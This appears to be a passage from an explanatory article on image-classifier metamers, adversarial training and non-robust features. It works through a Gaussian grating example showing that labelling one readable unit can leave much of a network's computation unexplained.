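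Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of different networks, people and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore specific to that network. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues found non-robust features that many networks share.

The search favours strange images because it starts from noise and can stop at the first match, even though the original photograph would also match. It shows that unrecognisable metamers exist and are easy to find, but it does not show how a network behaves on photographs. Feather and colleagues could not compute metamers for people because that would require access to the brain's activations. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses feedback from human observers instead.

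### Does adversarial training make networks more like people?

Adversarial training makes images generated using a network easier to recognise. Ilyas and colleagues started from noise and adjusted it until its activations matched those of a chosen image. The result resembled the chosen image when the network was adversarially trained, but not when it had standard training. Adversarial training also makes style transfer work with ResNets, which normally fail at it. Engstrom and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why VGG succeeds at style transfer. They measured how far a small perturbation to an image can move a layer's activations, relative to the usual distance between the activations of two images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet.

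Ilyas and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful. They analyse two classes with Gaussian distributions, as in the grating example. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if each variance s were

s′ = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the attacks used in training become stronger. With 1/λ = 0.25, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights change from 1 and 20 to 0.69 and 0.66. The gradient, which for a linear classifier is just the weights, pointed 76° away from the difference between the average cat and the average dog. The angle is now 32°, so a picture of the gradient would look more like that difference. The new classifier is right on 88% of clean images and 69% of attacked ones, so it gains robustness by giving up some of the information in the fine grating.

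In Feather and colleagues' first comparison, people recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained networks significantly more often than metamers from standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Penalising rough, noisy images during the search for metamers also made them easier to recognise, but by less. Metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. People also chose from only 16 categories, which makes even badly distorted images easier to identify.

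More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both measures than the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Two versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised metamers much more often from the version that smoothed before subsampling.

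Recognisable images show only one kind of agreement between networks and people. In Subramanian and colleagues' noise tests, the more robust networks were less like people.

### What a readable unit leaves out

In their main experiments, Feather and colleagues left out the constraints that make feature visualisations look natural, because these can hide how far a network's representations differ from human perception. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that if a network uses non-robust features, an explanation of its answers that shows only what people can recognise leaves out part of what the network uses.

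A researcher can therefore label one unit correctly and still know little about the rest of the computation. Suppose the two gratings in the earlier example are units, and the researcher correctly labels the coarse one but dismisses the fine one as noise. For a typical cat, the coarse unit contributes 1 to the ordinary classifier's score and the fine unit contributes 20 × 0.2 = 4, so the label explains only a fifth of the score. Removing the coarse unit lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 97.7%, while removing the fine unit lowers it to 84%. After the robust training described above, the coarse unit supplies 84% of the score, so the same label explains most of it.
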